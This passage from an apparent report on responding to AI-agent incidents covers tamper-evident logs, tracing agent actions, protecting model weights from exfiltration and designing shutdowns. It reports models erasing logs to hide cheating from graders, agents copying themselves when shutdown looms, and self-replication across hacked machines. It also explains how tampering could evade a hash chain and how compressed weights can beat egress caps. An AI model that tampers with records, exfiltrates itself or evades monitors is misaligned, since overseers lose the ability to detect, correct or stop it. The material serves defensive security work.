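Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. Three systems keep logs: the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway. The agent's log passes every check for alteration and lists three emails with attachments. The gateway delivered four from the agent's account, so the agent's log may be unaltered but incomplete. It is also unclear who sent the fourth email, because a member of staff may have used the same account. For a different email, nobody can tell whether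 a person gave permission, because the firm lost an hour of the permission server's log while moving its storage.

Zhao advises auditors to call such questions undecidable and name the missing record. Responders still have to decide how to handle the fourth email. Treating it as the agent's until someone shows otherwise is usually the less harmful mistake, since it takes little more than a call to the recipient.

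### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The most direct protection is to have a separate system write the log, in storage the agent cannot write to. Typically, the agent has to send each tool call through a gateway, a program on another machine that logs the call, passes it on and then logs the result. Because the gateway logs the call before passing it on, a crash partway through still leaves a record. The storage accepts new entries but, like an immutable backup, does not allow changes or deletions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a system, in which the software running the agent holds neither the keys nor the rules.

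Checking an action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record, in which later changes can be detected, adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for both steps together, and a language model usually takes far longer than that to choose its next action. Making sure that nothing bypasses the gateway is harder. An agent that can run its own commands may be able to open a network connection directly, so engineers also have to block every other route out of its environment.

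Models sometimes try to interfere with records. After its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed past training and evaluation runs and published its findings in an August technical report. The models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide from automatic graders that they had cheated on a task. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that ultimately reached its graders or monitors. OpenAI found little evidence that the models were trying to get past human reviewers.

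Separate logging should produce this result, but the finding covers only observed attempts, and a review might miss one that fully succeeded. OpenAI also found that the models wrote very openly about these attempts in their reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. This reasoning is worth keeping, but it is an incomplete record because nothing forces a model to write down everything that influenced its choice.

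### A hash chain with one altered entry

Even a well-protected log may have a weak point, such as an administrator's password that an agent finds. Engineers therefore add a way to detect changes. A hash function turns any text into a short digest of fixed length. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. In a hash chain, each digest covers the new entry and the digest before it:

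> h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ m_i)

Here m_i is entry number i, h_(i−1) is the previous digest, ‖ means joining the two together, and H is the hash function.

In a toy version, each log entry is the number of customer records the retailer's agent deleted in one batch. The digest starts at 0, and each new digest is the last three digits of 7 × the previous digest + the new entry. After the second batch the digest is 124. The third entry is 350, so the next digest is 7 × 124 + 350 = 1,218, which becomes 218. The agent then gains access to the log and changes 350 to 35.

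| Entry | Original number | Original digest | Number after the change | Recomputed digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 012 | 12 | 012 |
| 2 | 40 | 124 | 40 | 124 |
| 3 | 350 | 218 | 35 | 903 |
| 4 | 25 | 551 | 25 | 346 |
| 5 | 8 | 865 | 8 | 430 |

If the agent changes only the number, an engineer who recomputes the chain gets 903 at entry 3, where the log has 218. If the agent also replaces that digest, the mismatch moves to entry 4. With the toy function, the agent could then hide both changes by changing entry 4 from 25 to 230, which brings the digest back to 551. A real function must make such an offsetting change impractical to find, as SHA-256 does.

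It is easier for the agent to recompute all the digests from entry 3 onwards. The new chain is consistent and ends in 430, so only someone who kept the original final digest, 865, elsewhere can tell that anything changed. The same is true if the agent deletes entries 4 and 5, because the remaining three still form a valid chain ending in 218.

Companies therefore need to keep copies of the latest digest where the agent cannot reach them. *aiAuthZ* suggests a storage service that blocks changes, or a public log. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a similar record for robots, notes that the longer the interval between copies, the more recent history could disappear without immediate detection. If the retailer sends out a digest every hour on the hour, an agent that takes over the log at 2:15 can erase everything it has done since 2:00. Sending a digest every minute reduces the gap to a minute.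 For high-stakes deployments, *AuthGuard-R* suggests sending one after every privileged action.

Some designs publish the digests on a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes one such design but acknowledges that trusted timestamping services and other public logs can serve a similar purpose. It also observes that if the operator controls the log, others still have to trust the operator. This matters to a regulator or an injured customer. The retailer's engineers mainly need protection from their own agent, so a separate account that the agent cannot reach is probably enough for them.

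An outside digest shows that entries are missing but cannot restore them. The engineers would know that the last part of the log was gone but not which records the agent had deleted, so they still need a second copy of the log.

### Evolving keys and Merkle trees

Sometimes a log has to stay for a while on a machine that the agent might take over, for instance when the connection to the log store is down. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to protect the entries already on such a machine. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere share a secret key, A_1. The machine uses this key to compute an authentication code for the first entry. It then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one:

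> A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards. An agent that takes over after entry 3 finds only the key for entry 4, so it can't compute a valid code for an altered entry 3. The trusted computer still has A_1, so it can compute every later key and check all the codes.

Schneier and Kelsey describe the method's limits. After the takeover, the agent can write anything to the log. It can also delete old entries, although the trusted computer will detect this when it next receives the log. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase remotely, such as a write-once disc or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a computer for this purpose. If the connection to the trusted computer were reliable and permanent, they would send it every entry immediately. Most agents run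 in data centres where such a connection exists, so evolving keys are most useful for protecting entries written while the connection is interrupted.

A plain chain is also slow to check, because the checker has to go through all of it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The logging system hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until only one, the root, is left. To prove that an entry is in the log, the system supplies the neighbouring digest at each level. The checker hashes the entry, combines the result with each supplied digest in turn, and compares the final digest with the root. Each level halves the number of digests, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs only 20 digests.

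*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a prototype log of 80 million events. The proof for one event takes up 3 kilobytes, while a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The log's keeper can also prove that today's version still includes everything in yesterday's, so anyone who kept yesterday's root hash can detect changes to earlier entries.

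This helps when the log belongs to someone else. If the retailer rents its model, the provider could prove that its log contains the retailer's entries without revealing other customers' entries. But somebody has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach warn that a log keeper who knows nobody will audit an entry can change it undetected.

### Events the log never contained

All of these methods protect log entries only after they are written. If the agent deletes 500 records by a route that nobody logs, the chain stays intact but contains no record of the deletion. If the log receives "35" instead of "350", the chain protects the wrong number from later changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that uses hashes, encryption and a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

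To test how serious this gap is, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to a harness, the program that carries out a model's tool calls and usually also writes the log. They then made the harness write false logs in 28 runs. The chain verified in all 28, although the harness had left out the model's reply in 14 and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14.

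They also kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. Comparing the ledger with the log exposed all 28 falsehoods. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log had been invented. In a stricter test, with rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

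The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the widely used harness SWE-agent saved logs that lacked some of the model's tool calls. When the model sent several calls at once, for example, the harness rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs still looked orderly. A company can therefore lose part of its record even when the model has not misbehaved.

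Readers often miss changes to a log, so careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record to compare it with. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 logs and gave the altered and original versions to AI models and people. The AI model that best distinguished altered logs from originals caught 49% of the altered ones, and panels of three people caught 37%.

The source of the second record matters. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues set up a harness to change failing test results to passes before the model saw them. The false results also appeared in the ledger of model traffic. Only the ledger of programs that had run, which included each test's success or failure code, revealed the changes. It did so in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

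The coding tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and a determined opponent would be harder to catch than a faulty harness. When Dai and colleagues gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to defeat them, it found a weakness. They fixed it with a small change to the rules, which then caught every attempt in the next round but raised a few false alarms.

They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. AI models did the examination, and two models from different companies agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. A company that rents its model may still have a second record without knowing it, because the model's provider may keep copies of the calls. When Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, each matched their ledger exactly. The retailer should find out now how long its provider keeps such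 copies and how quickly it would release them.

### Tracing an action to its source

At OpenAI, many research workloads used the same credential for an internal store of software packages. A log entry made with a shared credential shows that one of many agents acted, but not which one. If each agent session has its own credential, responders can trace an action to that session and cancel its access without stopping the others. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July 2026.

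Delegation makes it harder to trace an error to its source. Suppose a retailer's employee asks a planning agent to restock a shop, and the planning agent gives a bad order to a purchasing agent, which then makes a wrong payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports that existing permission systems typically keep only the most recent caller. The retailer might therefore disable the purchasing agent but leave the planning agent running.

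Tallam proposes an identity that carries the whole chain of delegation, from the employee to the last agent. Each link can pass on only part of its own authority. If the employee may spend £1,000 and gives the planning agent a limit of £200, no agent further down can spend more than £200. When responders find a faulty agent, they can use the chain to see who gave it the task and the most it could have been allowed to do. Tallam has tested the core of this design but not the full system with live agents.

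Digital signatures can make these identities harder to fake. An agent's session signs each tool call with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the agent can read the private key, it can copy it to another program, and the signature then shows only that the caller had the key. The key should therefore stay in a separate service that signs on the agent's behalf.

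A signature also does not show that anyone permitted the action. One email in Zhao's invented case has a confirmation that a user apparently clicked in the agent's chat window, but the permission server has no matching approval. According to the IETF draft, such confirmations do not "by themselves constitute authorization". A stronger record would link the email to a server approval that names the recipient and attachment.

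Responders also need to know where the software and the model came from. Frameworks such as in-toto and SLSA record what each step in building a program produced in a signed statement. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes extensions of this idea to AI, including Atlas, which uses trusted hardware and public logs to document how a machine-learning pipeline produced a model. With these signed records, responders can check whether the model file has changed by comparing the digest of the running model with that of the approved one. This check does not detect a dangerous tendency that the approved model acquired in training. *NovaFabric* also notes that these frameworks seal finished products and fit poorly with the branching, unpredictable course of an agent's run, so they cannot replace the log of what the agent did.

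### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

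None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Zhao gives the new dates for Article 12 as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The retention duties in Articles 19 and 26 belong to the same set of high-risk obligations. According to Modulos, which sells AI-governance software, high-risk systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The company says those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

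The law will do little for many of the companies that need these records. The retailer's clean-up agent would probably not count as high-risk. For systems that do, Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given question or who should write them. Six months may also be too short a time to keep records, since the breaches in Farhang and Grossklags's data took an average of 198 days to discover.

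### The privacy objection

A full log of an agent's work contains customers' messages, confidential documents and a detailed account of what employees asked the agent to do. It may also contain passwords. Keeping all this in one place creates a target for thieves and a tool for monitoring staff. The objection is more serious if nobody can delete entries. That protection makes the log trustworthy, but it also makes errors hard to correct and may leave the company unable to honour a customer's legal right to have personal data erased.

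Encryption can address some of the privacy risk of keeping these records. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator disclose selected entries. Schneier and Kelsey's method encrypts each entry with its own key, which depends on the type of entry, so an investigator can receive the keys for database changes without being able to read customers' messages.

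An entry's contents can also be deleted. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted contents after a set period but keeps the entry's digest and the decision it recorded. The chain still verifies because it covers the digest, not the contents. If the contents are short and predictable, such as a phone number, someone with the plain digest can recover them by hashing every possible value until one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing, and deleting that value along with the contents, prevents this.

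Companies can also collect less data by limiting a second record to the fields needed to check the first, as Zhao recommends. For example, a mail gateway can store an attachment's digest instead of the attachment.

To protect privacy, a company has to give up some ability to recover. It might keep full log contents for a month, but for a year keep a list of who changed which record and when. If it discovers in the third month that an agent had been altering delivery addresses, it will know which customers to contact, but it will have to ask them for their addresses.

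## Keeping weights and running copies within reach

A good log can show that an agent copied its model's weights to an outside server, but it cannot undo the copying, and the developer cannot switch off a model running there.

A copy in an unknown place is worse than most other damage because the usual repairs don't work on it. A developer can shut a model down, retrain it to remove a dangerous tendency, or delete its weights, but each of these affects only the copies the developer knows about. Retraining, for instance, produces new weights and leaves any stray copy of the old ones unchanged. A copy that is still running can also keep causing new losses, whereas the loss has a fixed size when the retailer's agent deletes customer records.

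It is also impossible to prove that every copy is gone because, as with Zhao's audits, that would require a complete record of every route the weights could have taken. Developers therefore have to do most of the work before an incident.

### Five kinds of uncontrolled copy

| What has happened | Who controls the hardware | What responders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration: an AI system has copied its own weights to a place outside the developer's control | Outsiders, who may not know about it | Find every host and have its owner shut the copy down |
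| People have stolen the weights | The thieves, or a company they rent from | Search for the copy while the thieves hide it and pay for it |
| A copy is running unsupervised on the developer's own machines | The developer | Find it and switch it off |
| An agent persists through stolen access to a hosted model and holds no weights | The model's provider | Cancel the access |
| The developer has published the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Deal with single copies, since nobody can recall the rest |

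If a model exfiltrates its own weights, criminals could then steal them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that the outside server holding the weights may be less secure than the company's own servers, so theft is a risk even if the model never manages to operate by itself.

Anthropic treats an unsupervised copy on its own machines as a separate danger. Such a copy might have its own accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, or it might use the company's ordinary service with special privileges. The company can cut the power once it finds the copy, so the incident is still recoverable. But the copy could do harm before then, because it is already inside the network that holds the weights. Anthropic lists exporting the weights among the fast attacks that the copy might complete before monitoring detects them.

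Stolen access to a hosted model is the easiest of these to end. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University (2025) mainly tested downloadable models, because an agent that calls a remote model can't make an independent copy. If the provider shuts down its server, the agent and all its copies stop. But the agent's program may survive, and it could start again with a stolen key for another provider's model.

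A case at Anthropic shows how quickly a provider can act once it knows about misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it in April 2026, and nobody took any weights. But the route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, so nearly all the delay was in detection.

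An AI system could copy itself just to finish a task, without any wish to survive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents have to keep a service available while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down. Starting another copy is an obvious way to do that. Anthropic likewise thinks that if Mythos Preview ever tried to exfiltrate itself, the attempt would most probably be a reckless way around an obstacle in a long task. Responders who wait for signs of a sinister motive may therefore act too late.

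### Taking stock of the weights

Training produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights. Researchers copy them for experiments and engineers copy them to other data centres, so after a few months the developer may not know how many there are. An inventory should list each checkpoint's digest, its location, who can read it and which running instances have loaded it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends searching for improperly stored weights and correcting the problem.

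The inventory, like an agent's log, needs to be checked against a second record. Suppose a developer has listed 40 checkpoints of 1 TB each, but its storage system shows 43 TB in use. The extra 3 TB may be harmless data or three forgotten checkpoints, so someone has to check. The comparison can miss a compressed copy if the total size of the other files on the system fluctuates by more than the size of the copy.

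The second record for running instances is accelerator use. A busy chip that no listed instance accounts for might be running an unauthorised copy. Anthropic expects some protection from this, because accelerators are scarce and many of its employees might notice unexplained use, but it rates that protection as weak. Automatically comparing the list of instances with the chips in use would presumably work better than relying on employees to notice, as long as agents can't edit the list.

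### Keys, approvals and narrow interfaces

Encryption is one of the few measures that can make a copy harmless even if nobody knows where it is. A thief who takes an encrypted file without its key cannot run it, and if the developer then destroys every copy of the key, the file stays unusable permanently. Each checkpoint should have its own key, because destroying a shared key would also disable the known-good version that the developer wants to return to.

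The key must be stored where an intruder on the server cannot read it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced models, calls for a secure component inside each accelerator that stores keys where the host computer cannot read them.

Protecting a model while it runs is harder, because its weights must then be unencrypted and whoever controls an ordinary server can copy them from memory. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by having the accelerator decrypt the weights internally and encrypt any data before the host can read it. The accelerator also supplies cryptographic proof of its identity and the code it is running, so a separate key service can release the decryption key only to approved hardware running approved code.

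Current products fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the host's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, and that vendors do not claim their commercial products withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also leak data by combining several operations that are each permitted, and no current product prevents this. Chipmakers take years to build new security features, so a developer can't order them after an incident.

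Requiring two people to approve access to the weights guards against a single stolen account. Under the system Anthropic described in its May 2025 report on its new security safeguards, an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. The physical key matters especially for AI systems, because an agent that has taken over two employees' accounts could otherwise approve its own request. But the servers that answer customers need the weights all day, and nobody approves each use, so an intruder on those servers would not need either person's approval.

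Most programs don't need access to the weights. They can send requests and receive replies through a narrow interface, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends. An outsider can still train an imitation of the model by collecting enough replies. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can reproduce by training a successor on their own outputs, but judges this technically and economically infeasible for large models for now.

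### Capping what can leave

A large model's weights take up far more space than the documents and passwords that intruders usually steal. Developers can exploit this by capping egress, the data that leaves their protected network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 TB if the developer stores each parameter in one byte.

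> time to copy the weights out = size of the copy ÷ permitted egress

Copying 1 TB of model weights over a connection that carries 100 MB per second takes about 2.8 hours. If the whole data centre can send out only 10 GB a day, it takes 100 days, or 25 days if an intruder first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size.

The cap postpones the first unrepairable loss in the timing inequality. With 2.8 hours, the developer has to detect the theft, decide what to do and cut the connection within one night shift. With 100 days, a weekly review of outgoing traffic might be enough, though not for an organisation as slow to notice an intrusion as the average in Farhang and Grossklags's data.

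Engineers compress a model about fourfold when they want it to keep running efficiently, but thieves can compress it further if they are willing to repair the copy afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, then restored it with further training on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used. Its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 1.6%. Random weights given the same further training did no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge had survived in the compressed file.

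They also use a simple model of detection in which the developer has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The table applies this formula to the trillion-parameter model with the 10 GB daily cap and an assumed 2% chance of detection per day.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the copy | Days needed | Chance the theft goes unnoticed |
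|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 TB | 100 | 13% |
| 2 | 250 GB | 25 | 60% |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 14.4 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 1.25 | 98% |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter because they could reconstruct its weights closely, but they did not test the restored model on tasks. They think larger models compress better, but their own results are mixed. A 7-billion-parameter model scored only 48.5 out of 100 on the knowledge test at 1.52 bits per parameter, although it had received far less repair training. Developers would still be unwise to set a cap on the assumption that fourfold compression is the limit.

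The calculation also assumes that all outgoing data shares one cap. If the same weights are at ten sites and each may send 10 GB a day, an intruder with access to all ten could take a different part from each and finish in 10 days. It assumes too that no other route exists, such as a portable drive or a cloud partner with looser rules. The limit has to hold even after an intruder has taken over the servers, so Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests measuring the traffic with several separate devices, so that a flaw in one does not hide a theft.

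A daily cap on outgoing data slows a thief, but a patient one still gets the whole file eventually. The developer can make this harder by repeatedly rearranging the weights. Much of a model's internal order is arbitrary, so shuffling it doesn't have to change any of the model's answers. Pieces stolen on different days then don't fit together unless the thief works out how to undo each shuffle.

Measuring all egress also helps after an incident. If the devices have recorded 60 GB leaving since the model was trained, and experts agree that a usable copy would take up at least 100 GB, the developer can say that no complete copy left over the network. This is about as close as anyone can come to proving that there is no stray copy, but it depends on the experts being right about the smallest usable size.

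If a copy gets out, a forensic watermark can help to identify it, but only after someone has found it. The watermark is a pattern hidden in the weights that shows where they came from. Brown and colleagues found that it takes few resources and is reasonably robust. They consider it the most promising of the three defences they studied, ahead of shuffling and of making weights harder to compress.

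### What a cap costs

A strict cap also restricts paying customers. In its 2024 proposal, Redwood Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company was producing about 100 billion words a day. At roughly six bytes per word, that is 600 GB, or 60 times the cap in the example.

Text compresses very well, though, and Redwood Research proposes using a weaker model to compress it. The weaker model runs both inside and outside the protected data centre and predicts what the stronger model will write. The inside machines then need to send only enough information to correct the predictions. In a small experiment, this took less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, Altman's 100 billion words come to about 18 GB, which is still nearly twice the cap. Redwood Research hopes to reach 0.1 bits per token, which would cut the total to 1.8 GB, but doubts its method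 can get there without further measures, such as training the stronger model to be more predictable.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further by having a less capable model, outside the protected area, write all replies to users. That model sends short questions to the most capable model, whose answers take up only a few bits.

Customers' prompts don't count towards the cap because they are incoming data. The model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside, but responders who want to examine it after an incident would then have to do so there. Images, audio and video are much more difficult because they take up far more space than text. A cap high enough for a video service would also let a thief take out correspondingly more data.

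These limits may burden research more than customers. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each protected area to a single building and require encrypted drives for any transfer above the cap. They accept that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Redwood Research estimated only about a 25% chance that a cap could rule out theft over the network with little effort, but a 60% chance that it would be a useful line of defence with some effort.

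Intruders may hide weights inside ordinary replies, so *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would really have produced each reply, which leaves less room for hidden data. It also recommends letting a message out only if it answers an incoming request, which would prevent an AI system from starting a transfer without an outside accomplice.

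### What developers report about their security

A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave the industry a common scale of five security levels, based on the attackers a developer could withstand, starting with amateurs. At level 5, a developer could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft standard focuses on measures that take a long time to put in place, so that developers can reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It contains no measures specific to a misaligned AI system, although they say that defences against states would overlap substantially with those needed against such a system.

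Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it adopted its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which belongs to its own scale rather than RAND's. The standard added more than 100 controls, including two-person approval and a preliminary egress cap. Anthropic then expected the cap to become tight enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. The standard covers threats from criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not from states that target the company specifically or insiders who already have access to the systems that process weights. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that the standard had proved feasible and that the company had been improving the safeguards since adopting it.

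Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview is less reassuring. The company says its security measures make any given attempt to export the weights "somewhat unlikely to succeed", and it considers them only a weak reason for confidence that self-exfiltration will not cause serious harm. It relies more on the model's apparent lack of any tendency to try, and on the limited harm an escaped copy could do. The first of these is a judgement about the model's disposition, which responders can least rely on during an incident. Anthropic also acknowledges that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for irreversible actions.

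According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends RAND's security level 4 for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. This is a goal, and it doesn't mean that any company has reached that level.

### Tests of self-replication

Pan and colleagues asked 32 AI systems to copy themselves, without telling them how. Each system was a language model with a program that let it run commands. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original, could do everything the original could, and answered requests. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials.

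The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Each model had only ten trials, so 10% means one success, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Still, one success shows that the smaller model can do it, and a model of that size can run on a personal computer.

These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found that stronger models could complete few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that the software around the model explains part of the gap, and they published their software so that others could check. The tasks also differed. Pan and colleagues asked for one complete copy on a machine available to the system, while the companies tested a range of separate skills.

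Pan and colleagues also tested scenarios that made copying harder or gave the system a reason to copy itself. In one, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being asked. The researchers wrote this scenario to prompt such behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about normal use.

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers the component skills of replication, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. The institute later reported that success on these tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60%. Success at full replication could be much lower, because a model has to complete every step. If replication took four steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), though it would do better if it could retry failed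 steps.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, reports the first case in which a model broke into another machine and installed a working copy of itself there, with all its weights. The copy then did the same to another machine, and the chain continued for three hops. None of the earlier complete tests required the system to break into the machine it copied itself to.

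The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These models' weights are not public, so they had to install the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in substantially fewer. The 81% measures skill at breaking in and installing a large model. It does not cover getting Opus 4.6's own weights out of Anthropic, which would be the hardest step for that model. The figure also depends on how well the researchers defended the targets, so it does not predict success against a company with good security.

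In all these tests, a trial ends once the copy is running. Pan and colleagues stopped their larger models after two hours at most. The copies did not have to pay for hardware or keep running for weeks, and no one was trying to find them.

### Whether an escaped copy could last

The first reason to doubt that the copy would survive is the hardware it needs. To run at a useful speed, the trillion-parameter model needs about 1 TB of accelerator memory for its weights alone, or eight chips with 140 GB each. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, they cost about $17,500 a month, which the copy would have to earn or steal without anyone asking who the customer was. Compressing the weights to get them past an egress cap increases the hardware needed, because the thief has to train the model again before it works properly, and training takes more memory than running.

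Anthropic makes a similar argument about Mythos Preview. It judges that running a self-sufficient operation undetected would be near or beyond the limits of the model's abilities, and that an escape appears less likely to cause major or irreversible harm than most other dangers it considered. But Anthropic sells the model it was assessing, and it warns that its findings, from April 2026, do not automatically carry over to similar later models.

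Defenders can also look for the copy. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise* and concluded that the most reliable place to look is the traffic to the few large companies that run advanced models for others. Unusual bills and purchases of computing power could also be clues. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments track advanced AI chips, partly through features that report a chip's location. Their proposal is aimed at terrorists and hostile states, but the same records would help find a large model on hardware that nobody can account for.

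Traffic to model providers is most useful for detecting agents that use a hosted model. An escaped copy with its own weights doesn't need to call one. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less and less as a system moves from the cloud to local machines. They rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected replication across infrastructure as low, but high if regulators get access to providers' private data. No one has been able to test these methods on a real escape, because there is no confirmed case. The lack of cases is consistent with survival being hard, but also with no capable system having tried yet, or with one having gone unnoticed.

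Those who think a copy could last reply that it could be small. A model with 14 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 14 GB, which fits on a single high-end graphics card in a home computer, and tracking advanced chips would not reveal it. Small models are less capable, so such a copy would probably do less damage and be worse at hiding and at earning enough to cover its costs. But models of a given size have tended to become more capable, and an operator, human or AI, could use a small copy as a stopgap until better hardware became available.

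Another reply is that the copy could spread to many hosts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that responders cannot contain such a system at a single point and must disable every copy. Suppose there is one copy at first, and each copy makes one more every day. After a week there are 128. If responders find and stop 95% of them, about six are left, and these could grow back to 128 in less than five days, so finding most of the copies might achieve little. However, no test has come close to showing that a system could keep up this rate against real defenders, and every new host creates another chance for someone to notice.

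The argument that a copy could not support itself does not apply if people provide the hardware and money it needs. Thieves would do this for a model they had stolen, and a sympathiser or a criminal customer might do it for a model that had escaped by itself.

The obstacles seem strongest for a large model acting alone and weakest for a small model or one with human help. They are also strongest at the beginning, when there may be one copy on one rented server and a single hosting company can end the incident. If copies have spread to hundreds of machines in several countries, responders need the cooperation of owners who may not know they are hosting one.

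## Designing a shutdown that still works when it is needed

Even when responders can reach every copy of a model, they need a way to stop it, often called a kill switch. In practice, an agent's work is spread over several systems rather than one machine with a single off button. The model may run on a provider's computers, the program that carries out its tool calls may run on the company's own computers, and a bank or mail server may act on those calls later.

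*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) separates the model from the program that runs it. To send an email, the model only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Because that program is conventional software, engineers can stop it in the usual ways, such as closing the account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

### What each level of shutdown stops

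Responders can step in at several levels, from a single process to the power supply. Something may keep running at each of them.

| What responders shut off | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One process | That run of the agent | Subagents, other copies, scheduled jobs and requests already sent |
| The agent's credentials | New actions that need those credentials | Sessions already open, actions under other credentials and queued payments |
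| Its network access | New contact with other systems | Work on the agent's own machine, and jobs it has started elsewhere |
| The model service | New decisions by every agent that uses the service | Ordinary programs the agents wrote or scheduled, and agents that can switch to another model |
| All known copies of a model | Every instance in the developer's inventory | Copies outside the inventory, and everything the agents have already set in motion |
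| Power to a data centre | Every computer in the building | Copies and queued work elsewhere, and code already released to customers |

The retailer's engineers could end the clean-up agent's process in seconds, but if the agent has started a second copy of itself, that copy will go on deleting records. Many companies also run software that automatically restarts a failed process, so the agent may come back a moment later. Cancelling the agent's credential for the live database stops both copies from deleting records, as long as the engineers also close any open sessions. Cancelling the credential is the better choice unless the shop's own software uses the same one, in which case the shop would shut down too.

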